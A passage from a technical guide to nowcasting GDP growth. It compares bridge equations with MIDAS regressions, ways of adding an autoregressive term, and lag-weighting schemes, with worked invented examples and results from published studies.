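The example also shows the tendency of AR forecasts to miss turning points. At the end of week 7, the monthly model forecasts growth of 0.4% and 0.3% in months 2 and 3, both above average, while the weekly index has fallen to −1.2, a drop that neither equation uses.

Other ways to fill in the missing months have their own problems. Coverdale's program averages the months already published, which assumes that the missing ones will match them. With only month 1 published, it uses 0.6 for every month and the nowcast is 0.63%. The Portuguese equations extend each series along its recent trend, which is also a poor guide at a turning point. Linzenich and Meunier forecast the missing months with a vector autoregression (VAR), a model in which each series depends on the recent past of all the others. A fall in a survey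 can then affect the forecast for retail sales, but each revision is harder to trace.

A bridge equation weights months 3, 2 and 1 of the quarter in the fixed ratio 1:2:3, and adding earlier quarters of the indicator changes only the weights on earlier months. The fixed weights are sensible if the indicator moves with GDP month by month, because GDP growth compares quarterly totals. They are a poor fit for an indicator that leads GDP by a month or two, such as building permits. Even so, Schumacher found that neither bridge equations nor MIDAS regressions, which estimate the weights, consistently performed better.

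The forecaster can re-estimate the quarterly equation only when a new quarter is complete, so the month 2 release changes *X* but not the coefficients 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With 80 quarters of data, one more would normally change them very little. The delay therefore has little effect on the forecast unless the relationship between the indicator and GDP is shifting.

The pandemic was such a case, and updating the coefficients didn't solve the problem. Coverdale's test used an equation with retail sales, industrial production, payrolls and consumer sentiment, none of which directly measured the collapse in spending on services. The nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 was −3.2%, and the actual figure was −8.2%, not annualised. The nowcast for the third quarter was 4.7%, compared with an actual 7.5%, and for the fourth it was −1.6%, compared with an actual 1.1%. Coverdale attributes the fourth-quarter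 error to the coefficients over-adjusting to the rebound.

Those three quarters account for roughly four-fifths of the squared error in the test, so the headline result is weak evidence of accuracy in normal times. The RMSE of 0.95 was much lower than the 1.75 of a simple AR model, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only retail sales and industrial production, the RMSE was 1.83, slightly worse than the AR model.

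The ECB's older bridge equations had a similar problem. They were reasonably accurate until late 2019 and then deteriorated, partly because they lacked hard data on services and partly because surveys had become a less reliable guide to output. The new version was more accurate than the old one between 2022 and mid-2025, but less accurate before the pandemic. The ECB's published staff projections, which include judgement, were more accurate than either version over the later period.

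### Using weekly data

The weekly version follows the same steps. The forecaster fits an AR model to the weekly series, uses it to forecast the rest of the quarter's 13 weeks, converts all 13 weeks to one quarterly figure and puts that figure into the quarterly equation.

For a series that already fluctuates around a fixed value, such as the invented weekly index, the quarterly value is the average of the weekly values. The seven published weeks add up to −2.7. If the weekly model forecasts each week as 0.8 times the one before, the next six weeks are −0.96, −0.77, −0.61, −0.49, −0.39 and −0.31, and the quarter's average is −0.48. If the index instead stays at −1.2, the average is −0.76. The choice of weekly model matters a lot because six of the quarter's 13 weeks are still forecasts.

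Week-on-week growth rates again need triangular weights. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) derives them for annual growth, which depends on 103 weekly rates. For a 13-week quarter, the same reasoning gives 25 rates. Their weights rise from 1/13 to a peak of 1 at the quarter's first week, then fall back to 1/13. Year-on-year rates don't need triangular weights, because each week is already compared with the same week a year earlier. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) therefore uses simple averages to link weekly year-on-year growth to monthly and quarterly year-on-year growth, treating every month as four weeks.

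A forecaster can also average only the weeks already published, which here gives −0.39, instead of forecasting the rest. The forecaster then has to fit the quarterly equation to the average of the same seven weeks in every past quarter, so Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, use thirteen equations, one for each week of the quarter.

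## Building a MIDAS regression with an autoregressive term

A MIDAS regression estimates from past data how much each month counts and uses only months with published data, whereas a bridge equation fixes the weights in advance and needs forecasts for the missing months.

In *The MIDAS Touch*, Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004) developed the method mainly for finance, for example to predict from daily prices how much a share will fluctuate over a longer period. For economics, they also suggest regressing quarterly growth on monthly inflation without first averaging inflation to quarters. Averaging loses the order of the monthly figures, so monthly growth of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same average as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, although the first series is slowing and the second is speeding up.

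Ghysels and colleagues show that in large samples a regression on the faster series gives more precise estimates than one on the averaged series. However, 80 quarters is a small sample, and each extra coefficient leaves less data for estimating the others. Six months of daily prices would need 132 coefficients if each day had its own. Most MIDAS regressions therefore make the weights follow a smooth curve with two or three parameters.

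### The equation

With one monthly indicator, the equation is

*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *λ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₁ (*w*₁ *x*ₘ + *w*₂ *x*ₘ₋₁ + … + *w*ₖ *x*ₘ₋ₖ₊₁) + *e*ₜ,

where *y* is GDP growth, *λ* *y*ₜ₋₁ is the AR term, *x*ₘ is the newest published month of the indicator and *k* is the number of months in the equation. The lag weights *w* add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling *β*₁ and halving all the weights would give exactly the same nowcast, so the data couldn't determine either. With it, *β*₁ is the effect on growth of a one-point rise in all *k* months.

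Simpler equations are special cases of this one. Equal weights on a quarter's three months give the quarterly average. A weight of 1 on the last month and 0 on the others is the same as using only that month, as Clements and Galvão (2006) point out in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*. Once all three months are out, the bridge equation in the example is also a special case, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 and a slope of 0.9.

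Monthly indicators often extend past the last quarter with a GDP figure. Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos (2010) call these extra months leads in *Should macroeconomic forecasters use daily financial data and how?* On 18 November 2026, the newest GDP figure was for the third quarter and retail sales ran through October, so the equation had one lead, October.

### One equation for each date

The right weights depend on the date. Month 1 tells a forecaster less about the whole quarter than months 1 and 2 together, so an equation fitted with month 1 as its newest observation is wrong once month 2 is out. When a new month arrives, the forecaster shifts the window forward in every past quarter and estimates all the coefficients again. For a nowcast of the fourth quarter of 2026 from retail sales alone, this takes six equations:

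| Dates | Newest retail sales | Newest GDP growth | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 October | August | 2nd quarter | 2 |
| 15–28 October | September | 2nd quarter | 3 |
| 29 October–16 November | September | 3rd quarter | 0 |
| 17 November–15 December | October | 3rd quarter | 1 |
| 16 December–mid-January | November | 3rd quarter | 2 |
| Mid-January–27 January | December | 3rd quarter | 3 |

The equation for 17 November regresses each past quarter's growth on the previous quarter's growth and on monthly data for the first month of the quarter and the two months before it. For the third quarter of 2026, those months are July, June and May. To make the nowcast, the forecaster puts the data for October, September and August into the fitted equation.

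A MIDAS regression forecasts growth directly, so it needs no forecast of the indicator, but the forecaster has to re-estimate the model for each horizon (Aastveit, Foroni and Ravazzolo, 2014, *Density forecasts with MIDAS models*). Schumacher treats direct forecasting as one of the main differences from bridge equations, which forecast iteratively.

A program estimates the model by searching over the parameters of the weight curve. For any given set of weights, the bracket in the equation is an ordinary quarterly series, so least squares gives the best *β*₀, *λ* and *β*₁. The program records the sum of squared errors, adjusts the parameters and repeats until the sum stops falling. The search can stop at a poor solution, so Clements and Galvão start it from several points. If every month has its own free coefficient, ordinary least squares is enough.

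Leads can improve accuracy a lot. Clements and Galvão forecast US growth from 1985 to early 2004 with the data available at the time. A MIDAS regression that used industrial production for the first two months of the quarter had an RMSE 22% lower than a quarterly model that used data only up to the previous quarter. When both used data only up to the previous quarter, the gap was 4%, so most of the gain came from the two extra months. For employment and factory capacity utilization, the gain was only 1–2% even with the extra months. None of these equations had an AR term.

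### The invented quarter with MIDAS

The example is at the end of week 7, with month 1 published. Suppose the equation for that date has a constant of 0.15, an AR coefficient of 0.2, a slope of 0.7 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three newest months, latest first, are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, so the weighted average is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45,

and the nowcast is

*y* = 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.565%.

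The bridge equation gave 0.56%. The closeness means nothing, because the coefficients of both equations are invented.

Suppose the month 2 figure is again −0.2. The equation for this date has its own coefficients, say a constant of 0.10, an AR coefficient of 0.15, a slope of 0.8 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is now 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the nowcast falls to 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.096 = 0.271%.

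Part of this fall comes from the change of equation. If month 2 had been 0.4, as the bridge equation's monthly model had forecast, the MIDAS nowcast would still have fallen from 0.565% to 0.511%. The MIDAS regression contains no forecast of month 2, so the change in the nowcast can't be calculated as a surprise multiplied by a weight, which makes it harder to explain to a committee.

### Why a plain AR term gives jagged weights

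Adding last quarter's growth as an autoregressive (AR) term also brings last quarter's monthly data into the equation indirectly, because that growth depended on those data. The AR term is therefore harder to add than it seems, even though it is just one more variable.

To see the effect, leave out the constant and the error, set the slope to 1 and suppose that all three months of the quarter are out. Let *S*ₜ be the weighted sum of the quarter's months, with 0.6 on month 3, 0.3 on month 2 and 0.1 on month 1. With an AR coefficient of 0.5,

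*y*ₜ = *S*ₜ + 0.5 *y*ₜ₋₁.

The same equation held a quarter earlier, so *y*ₜ₋₁ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + 0.5 *y*ₜ₋₂. Substituting this, and then doing the same for *y*ₜ₋₂ and so on, gives

*y*ₜ = *S*ₜ + 0.5 *S*ₜ₋₁ + 0.25 *S*ₜ₋₂ + …

Each earlier quarter has the same three weights, halved each time. Going back month by month, the implied weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15, 0.075, 0.025 and so on. They fall for three months and then jump, so the fourth-newest month counts three times as much as the third-newest, which is hard to justify economically.

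In *MIDAS Regressions*, Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006) call this pattern "seasonal" because it repeats every quarter, whether or not the indicator is seasonal. They advise using a plain AR term only with a seasonal indicator, which rules it out for almost all the seasonally adjusted series in a nowcast. Another solution is to use growth one month earlier as the AR term, but most countries don't publish monthly GDP.

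The jump is larger when the AR coefficient is larger. In the invented equation, where the coefficient is 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and the jump from 0.1 to 0.12 is hardly visible.

### Clements and Galvão's common factor

Clements and Galvão remove the jump by applying the AR coefficient to the indicator as well. In the notation above, their equation is

*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *λ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₁ (*S*ₜ − *λ* *S*ₜ₋₁) + *e*ₜ.

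The new term at the end of the bracket subtracts the weights that the AR term adds. With *λ* = 0.5, the AR term adds a weight of 0.3 on the fourth-newest month, and the new term takes it away. Every earlier month cancels in the same way, so only the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three newest months are left. Growth and the indicator now share the factor (1 − *λL*), where *L* means "one quarter earlier", hence the name common factor.

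The model is equivalent to one in which growth equals what the indicator implies plus an error, and a share *λ* of each quarter's error carries over to the next. Last quarter's growth therefore affects this quarter's estimate only to the extent that it differed from what the indicator implied.

In the invented quarter, this calculation needs the weighted average for last quarter's window, which covers month 1 of that quarter (0.1) and the two months before it. If those two months were both 0.2, the average is 0.14. With the same coefficients, the constant in the rewritten model is 0.15/(1 − 0.2) = 0.1875, so the indicator implied growth of 0.1875 + 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.286% last quarter. Actual growth was 0.5%, which is 0.214 percentage points higher, and a fifth of that gap, 0.043, carries over. For this quarter the indicator implies 0.1875 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.503%, so the nowcast is 0.545%, compared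 with 0.565% from the plain AR term. In practice the two versions would also have different coefficients.

The method assumes that growth and the indicator have the same autoregressive dynamics, so in the example a strong month affects GDP growth only while it is in the three-month window. That may be wrong for an indicator such as building permits, if a strong month leads to construction over the following year. A longer window would help, but the method would still assume the same dynamics for both series.

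Clements and Galvão first fit the equation without an AR term, then regress its errors on earlier errors to get an initial value of *λ*. They adjust growth and the indicator by subtracting *λ* times each one's earlier value, then estimate the weights again. They use the results as the starting point for a final search over all the coefficients together.

A test of the common-factor AR term on US growth from 1989 to mid-2002 used ten leading indicators, one at a time. At a horizon of one quarter, the term reduced the RMSE for nine of the ten. The average reduction over all ten was about 6%, and the largest was 21%, for share prices. But a simple AR model without any indicator was more accurate than every equation except the one with building permits. The test didn't include a MIDAS regression with a plain AR term, so it shows that past growth is useful but not whether the common factor is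 the best way to include it.

### Duarte's case for the plain AR term

Duarte (2014), in *Autoregressive augmentation of MIDAS regressions*, argues that the jagged weights are harmless, because a list of weights running back month by month isn't the response of GDP to anything. GDP growth exists only once a quarter. The meaningful question is how growth in this quarter and later ones responds to a one-point rise in a particular month, and there is a separate answer for each month of the quarter. The nine weights above, arranged this way, are:

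| One-point rise in | Same quarter | Next quarter | Quarter after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Month 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Month 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The values in each row halve every quarter. The list was jagged because it ran down the columns one after the other, mixing the effects of three different months.

Duarte also shows how a plain AR term can arise. Suppose monthly GDP depended on its value in the previous month, with a coefficient of 0.8, and on an indicator. Adding up to quarters would give a quarterly equation with an AR coefficient of 0.8³ = 0.51 and several monthly values of the indicator, without any common-factor restriction. *Yet another look at MIDAS regression* (2016) also starts from a hypothetical high-frequency model and finds that a correct MIDAS regression usually includes past values of the target, many indicator values and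 a moving-average term, which lets part of one period's shock affect the next.

The argument about responses is convincing, but it doesn't show which version forecasts better. Duarte compared them on euro area growth from 2007 to 2012, with industrial production, a survey of economic sentiment and daily share prices. The table shows each equation's RMSE for the current quarter divided by that of a simple AR model. The first three columns of results use the same type of smooth weight curve, and the last gives every month its own coefficient.

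| Indicator | Months of the quarter published | No AR term | Plain AR term | Common factor | Plain AR term, free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | 3 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Economic sentiment | 1 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | 2 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
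| Share prices | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |
| | 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| | 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |

With smooth weights, the common factor did better than the plain AR term for industrial production and sentiment at every date, and about as well for share prices. With free weights, the plain AR term did about as well as the common factor for industrial production from month 2 and was clearly the best for sentiment. However, free weights did almost as well for sentiment without any AR term (0.67, 0.66 and 0.67), so most of that gain came from the weights.

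Free weights could help the plain AR term because the common-factor equation also has a plain AR term, with six months of data in which the three older months have negative weights. Free weights can reproduce this pattern if it fits the data, but the smooth curve in Duarte's test can't reproduce it because it forces all the weights to have the same sign.

Duarte concludes that no version is always best and that the choice is empirical. The evidence is thin because the test covers only 24 quarters, including the 2008–09 recession, and uses revised data. A few very bad quarters probably account for much of the difference between the equations.

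The AR term may not matter much for a target like GDP growth. In simulations by Aastveit and colleagues, no version was clearly better when the target had low persistence, meaning that one value did little to predict the next. The versions with an AR term did better when persistence was high. Recent work mostly uses a plain AR term. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) includes one ordinary lag of GDP growth alongside daily, weekly and monthly data, and *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) gives each euro area country its own AR coefficients. *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2025) combines a plain AR term with freely estimated monthly weights and weekly weights that follow a smooth curve.

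For a monthly indicator, a plain AR term with free weights is a sensible first equation because ordinary least squares can estimate it. If the weights follow a smooth curve instead, the common factor is also worth trying.

### When last quarter's growth is not out

In the US, BEA doesn't publish growth for the previous quarter until about four weeks into the current one, so *y*ₜ₋₁ is missing until then. The direct solution is to replace it with the newest published figure, growth two quarters back, and estimate the equation in that form over the whole history. Clements and Galvão's equation for longer horizons does this.

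The older figure is usually worth much less. Substituting once in the plain AR equation gives

*y*ₜ = *S*ₜ + *λ* *S*ₜ₋₁ + *λ*² *y*ₜ₋₂.

With *λ* = 0.2, the coefficient on growth two quarters back is 0.04, so a one-point difference in that growth rate changes the nowcast by only 0.04 points, and leaving the term out would do little harm. With *λ* = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.25 and the term is worth keeping. In both cases last quarter's months now have their own weights, so the window should cover six months instead of three. If the plain AR equation is correct, the best weights for those six months are the jagged ones, which a smooth curve can't match.

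The other solution is to nowcast last quarter first and use the result as *y*ₜ₋₁, as in a bridge equation. By the middle of the first month, most of last quarter's monthly data are out, so this nowcast should be fairly accurate. A 0.3-point error in it adds 0.06 points to the error for the current quarter if *λ* is 0.2, and 0.15 if *λ* is 0.5.

Revisions to last quarter's growth also change the nowcast. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% at an annual rate, or from 0.84% to 1.06% in quarterly terms. With an AR coefficient of 0.2, that revision alone would raise the fourth-quarter nowcast by 0.04 percentage points.

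A forecaster should also keep the equation with the older growth figure ready for later in the quarter, in case the newer figure is late. When BEA cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter of 2025, an equation that needed that quarter's growth had no value for its AR term on the usual date.

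## Choosing the lag weights

In the invented MIDAS equation, the three newest months had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Before estimating such weights, a forecaster has to decide how much to restrict them. Making the weights follow a smooth curve leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but the curve may have the wrong shape. Estimating each weight freely avoids that problem but requires a coefficient for every lag, and a weekly indicator has many lags.

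Let *j* count the lags, with *j* = 0 for the newest month or week, and let *k* be the number of lags in the window. The coefficient on lag *j* is the slope times the weight, *b*ⱼ = *β*₁*w*ⱼ. With the invented slope of 0.7, the three coefficients are 0.42, 0.21 and 0.07. The table lists six common weighting schemes and how many numbers each requires for a single indicator, including the slope.

| Scheme | Formula | 3 months | 13 weeks | Estimation |
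|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | *w*ⱼ = 1/*k* | 1 | 1 | least squares |
| Step function | one *b* for each block of lags | 2 | 3 | least squares |
| Polynomial Almon | *b*ⱼ = *c*₀ + *c*₁*j* + *c*₂*j*² | 3 | 3 | least squares |
| Exponential Almon | *w*ⱼ = exp(*θ*₁*j* + *θ*₂*j*²) / sum over all lags | 3 | 3 | numerical search |
| Beta | *w*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ^(*θ*₁−1) × (1−*z*ⱼ)^(*θ*₂−1) / sum over all lags, with *z*ⱼ = *j*/(*k*−1) | 3 | 3 | numerical search |
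| Unrestricted (U-MIDAS) | every *b*ⱼ is free | 3 | 13 | least squares |

### The shapes each scheme allows

Equal weights are right if every week matters equally. Otherwise, the average misses part of the indicator's effect, which can bias the slope, as Mogliani and Simoni (2019) point out in *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions*.

A step function splits the window into blocks, for example the newest four weeks, the next four and the oldest five, and gives every week in a block the same coefficient. The weights jump between blocks, which is a little artificial, but the method is easy to explain.

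The polynomial Almon scheme, which dates from 1965, makes the coefficients follow a curve such as a quadratic. They can rise, fall or change sign. With only three monthly coefficients, a quadratic does not reduce the number of parameters, because it can pass through any three points and so is equivalent to free weights.

Recent work often uses a cubic whose value and slope are both zero at the oldest lag, so that the weights fade out smoothly. For 13 weeks, every such cubic has the form *b*ⱼ = (12 − *j*)²(*a* + *cj*), which leaves only *a* and *c* to estimate. *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* uses this form for its weekly indicator. *MIDAS-QR with 2-Dimensional Structure* (2024) imposes the same two conditions, and *Words Matter* (2025) describes such restrictions as common.

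The exponential Almon scheme puts the quadratic inside an exponential, so no weight can be negative. If both parameters are zero, the weights are equal. If *θ*₁ is zero and *θ*₂ is negative, the weights fall with age. A positive *θ*₁ with a negative *θ*₂ can produce a hump. With *θ*₁ = 1.1 and *θ*₂ = −0.275, for example, the weights on five months are 0.10, 0.24, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.10, close to the bridge equation's 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11. In *MIDAS Regressions*, Ghysels and colleagues recommend keeping both parameters at or below zero so that the estimates are stable, but that restriction rules out a hump.

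Beta weights are similarly flexible. They are equal if both parameters are 1, decline with the lag if *θ*₁ = 1 and *θ*₂ is above 1, and have a hump if *θ*₁ = 1.6 and *θ*₂ = 7.5. With the formula in the table, the oldest lag has zero weight whenever *θ*₂ is above 1. For three months and parameters of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the window covers only two months. The free statistics program gretl has a version with a third parameter that allows a non-zero last weight.

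Exponential Almon and beta weights can't change sign within the window. This suited Ghysels and colleagues' forecasts of share-price volatility, which can't be negative, but Duarte's test suggested that some GDP equations need negative weights on the older months.

### Thirteen weeks worked out

With *θ*₁ = 0 and *θ*₂ = −0.02, the exponential Almon formula gives exp(0) = 1 for the newest of 13 weeks, exp(−0.02 × 1) = 0.980 for the one before and exp(−0.02 × 144) = 0.056 for the oldest. The 13 values add up to 6.690, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The table compares them with equal weights and with a step function of similar shape.

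| Weeks before the newest | Exponential Almon | Step function | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 6 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 7 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
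| 11 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.077 |

At the end of week 7 of the invented quarter, this window covers the quarter's seven weeks and the six before them. If the weekly index was 0 in those six earlier weeks, its weighted average is −0.41 with exponential Almon weights, −0.40 with the step function and −0.21 with equal weights. In this example, how fast the weights fall affects the nowcast much more than whether they fall smoothly. With a slope of 0.5, replacing equal weights with exponential ones lowers the nowcast by 0.10 points, while replacing the step function with the exponential curve changes it by less than 0.01.

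Some programs number the newest lag 1 instead of 0. One is midasr, an R package that Ghysels, Kvedaras and Zemlys (2016) describe in *Mixed Frequency Data Sampling Regression Models*. With that numbering, the same two parameters give the newest week a weight of 0.171 instead of 0.149, so a forecaster should check the numbering before copying parameters from one program to another.

### Least squares or a search

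Least squares works if the equation is a sum of known series, each multiplied by one unknown coefficient. The polynomial Almon scheme meets this condition once the forecaster rearranges it:

sum of *b*ⱼ*x*ₘ₋ⱼ = *c*₀ × (sum of *x*ₘ₋ⱼ) + *c*₁ × (sum of *j* *x*ₘ₋ⱼ) + *c*₂ × (sum of *j*² *x*ₘ₋ⱼ).

The three sums in brackets can be calculated from the data alone, and for the 13 weeks above they are −2.7, −1.1 and 4.5. The forecaster calculates them for every past quarter and regresses growth on the three series. These series are often highly correlated, which makes the estimates of the individual *c*s imprecise. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (2020) uses Legendre polynomials, which reduce this correlation.

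This rearrangement is impossible for exponential Almon and beta weights, because their parameters are inside exponents and in the denominator. These schemes therefore need the numerical search, and its result can depend on where it starts. Setting *θ*₂ to either −5 or −10 puts more than 99% of the weight on the newest week, so the fit is almost identical and the search has no clear direction. The same happens if the slope is close to zero, because the weights then barely affect the fit. The estimated weights for a weak indicator may therefore be arbitrary.

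Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011), in *U-MIDAS*, calculated the fit for 12 pairs of parameters and used the best pair as the starting point. A gretl script for US GDP starts the exponential Almon search from equal weights. The commercial program EViews fixes starting values for the weight parameters and estimates the remaining coefficients by least squares.

The forecaster should check that the numerical search for the lag weights converged. Ghysels, Kvedaras and Zemlys suggest starting a second algorithm from the point where the first one stopped. In their example with simulated data, a search reached its iteration limit after 502 evaluations without converging. Its estimates were close to those of another algorithm, but this was clear only after running both.

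A forecaster can also avoid the search. *Estimating MIDAS Regressions via OLS with Polynomial Parameter Profiling* (2016) proposes trying possible values of the weight parameters and estimating the slope and constant by least squares for each. This is particularly easy with beta weights if *θ*₁ is fixed at 1, because only one parameter is left to vary.

Reliable estimation matters more for a nowcast than for a one-off study, because each indicator needs several equations per quarter and the forecaster re-estimates them as data arrive. Victoria's Economic Bulletin, published by the Australian state's treasury, warns that exponential Almon models can have convergence problems and unstable coefficients. It describes polynomial Almon and step weights as better suited to repeated estimation.

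### What each extra coefficient costs

Suppose an equation has the right form and its error has variance *σ*². The nowcast will still be less accurate than *σ*² implies, because the coefficients are estimates. If least squares fits *p* coefficients to *n* quarters, the noise in them adds an average of *pσ*²/*n* to the squared error in those quarters. The cost is higher in a new quarter, which had no influence on the estimates. With normally distributed indicators, the expected squared error is approximately

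*σ*² × [1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)].

The table gives the extra squared error for equations with a constant, an AR term and one indicator. The row for a smooth curve is approximate because the formula assumes least squares.

| Lag weights | Coefficients | 60 quarters | 80 quarters | 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, free | 5 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 6 months, free | 8 | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| 13 weeks, smooth curve | 5 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
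| 13 weeks, free | 15 | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| 26 weeks, free | 28 | 90% | 55% | 39% |

For three months, a three-parameter curve has as many coefficients as free weights, and it makes the nowcast worse if its shape is wrong. For 13 weeks, the curve needs ten fewer coefficients. With 80 quarters of data, free weights are then better only if the curve's wrong shape adds more than about 16% to the error variance. For 60 trading days, least squares could not give a unique set of free weights from 60 quarters of data, because the equation would have more coefficients than observations.

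Free weekly weights are also hard to interpret, because neighbouring weeks are so similar that the regression can't separate their effects. Suppose a weekly index has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one week to the next, falling geometrically at longer lags. The variance of each free coefficient is then about (1 + 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²) = 9.5 times its value if the weeks were uncorrelated. With a typical equation error of 0.30 points and 80 quarters, the standard error of a coefficient is 0.30 × √(9.5/80) = 0.10. If the true slope of 0.5 is spread evenly over 13 weeks, each true coefficient is about 0.04, and more than a third of the estimates would have the wrong sign by chance. The errors in neighbouring coefficients partly cancel out, so the nowcast is less erratic than the weights.

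### Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher's simulations

Foroni and colleagues compared free weights with exponential Almon weights on simulated data with a known true process. They ran each experiment 500 times, with 100 quarters for estimation and 50 for testing. The indicator had 3, 12 or 60 values per quarter, to represent monthly, weekly and daily data. The equations with free weights had a plain AR term, and the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion to choose how many lags to keep, from a window of up to one and a half quarters. The equations with exponential Almon weights had the common-factor AR term.

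The table shows the mean squared error with free weights divided by the error with exponential Almon weights, so values below 1 favour free weights. Persistence is the share of a series' value that carries over from one month, week or day to the next. The results are for an indicator of medium strength and were almost the same for the other strengths.

| Persistence | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
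| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.24 |

Free weights were up to 9% better with monthly data and worse with weekly and daily data. The loss with weekly data is smaller than the formula above implies, probably because the criterion kept only a few lags. To check whether it had kept too few, Foroni and colleagues repeated the test with the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra coefficients less. With daily data and a persistence of 0.9, the ratio rose to 1.32, so the problem was too many coefficients.

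The design of the simulation explains part of this pattern. In the artificial economy, the target *y* depends on its own previous value with a coefficient *ρ* and on the previous value of the indicator with a coefficient *δ*. Substituting twice for monthly data gives

*y*ₘ = *ρ*³ *y*ₘ₋₃ + *δ*(*x*ₘ₋₁ + *ρ* *x*ₘ₋₂ + *ρ*² *x*ₘ₋₃) + error.

This equation has a plain AR term and no common factor, so the U-MIDAS regression has exactly the right form. Adding a common factor wrongly puts negative weights on the previous quarter's months. These weights are negligible at a persistence of 0.1 but large at 0.9, where *ρ*³ is 0.73. With daily data, the AR coefficient is *ρ*⁶⁰, which is almost zero, so the common factor does no harm. The true weights 1, *ρ*, *ρ*² and so on are also a special case of the exponential Almon curve. The advantage of free weights in monthly data may therefore come as much from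 the AR term as from the weights.

A further experiment avoids this problem because the true process is itself a MIDAS regression with exponential Almon weights and no AR term. Free weights still did better with monthly data (ratios of 0.90 to 0.98), but worse with weekly data (1.03 to 1.20) and daily data (1.03 to 1.27). Foroni and colleagues attribute the monthly result to the flexibility of free weights and to numerical problems in estimating the curve. The numerical problems are the more likely reason, because flexibility shouldn't help when the curve is correct. The monthly ratio was 0.98 for weights that peak at about lag 1, the most plausible of the three shapes for monthly GDP indicators. The other two shapes (0.90 and 0.95) have weights that rise with age across the whole monthly window. So the gain from free monthly weights could be very small in a realistic case.

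### The same comparison on actual GDP

Foroni and colleagues then nowcast US growth from 1985 to early 2011 with ten leading indicators, and euro area growth from 2003 to 2010 with about 140 indicators. Each equation used one indicator and at most six monthly lags. They used final rather than real-time data, but reproduced the publication delays. The table shows the average ratio of the MSE with free weights to the MSE with exponential Almon weights, as a range over the three months in which they made nowcasts.

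| Data and period | Fit to the estimation data | Nowcasts of new quarters |
|---|---|---|
| US, to 2006 | 0.92–0.97 | 1.01–1.03 |
| US, to early 2011 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.98–1.01 |
| Euro area, to 2006 | 0.87–0.89 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Euro area, to 2010 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.99–1.09 |

Free weights fit past data better almost everywhere because they have more coefficients, but they lost that advantage in new quarters. The gap is wider for the euro area, where the data began in 1996 and the first nowcast was estimated on at most 28 quarters. By the formula above, six free months, a constant and an AR term would add about 42% to the squared error in a sample that small, compared with 23% for a smooth curve. The financial crisis made the problem worse. Foroni and colleagues found that GDP's collapse and recovery around the turn of 2009 shifted the free coefficients substantially.

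The averages hide large differences between indicators. Over the longer US period, free weights lowered the MSE by 2% to 9% for building permits and raised it by 12% to 22% for orders of capital goods. Many of these equations were less accurate than a simple AR model, so it matters little which weights did better in them. Among the cases where at least one version beat the AR model, free weights were better in nine and the curve in eight.

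Foroni and colleagues conclude that the choice between free weights and a weight curve should depend on how each performs for the given indicator. The journal version of their paper, *Unrestricted mixed data sampling (MIDAS)* (2015), is more favourable to free weights and presents the GDP results as confirming the simulations. Allin (2017) reports on the gretl mailing list that free weights generally fit better but forecast worse in his experiments on US monthly and quarterly data. He adds that a fair test matches the number of parameters, not the number of lags. Three free monthly weights should therefore be compared with a three-parameter curve over a longer window, such as twelve months, because the purpose of the curve is to cover a long window with few parameters.

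### When a curve that fades to zero helps

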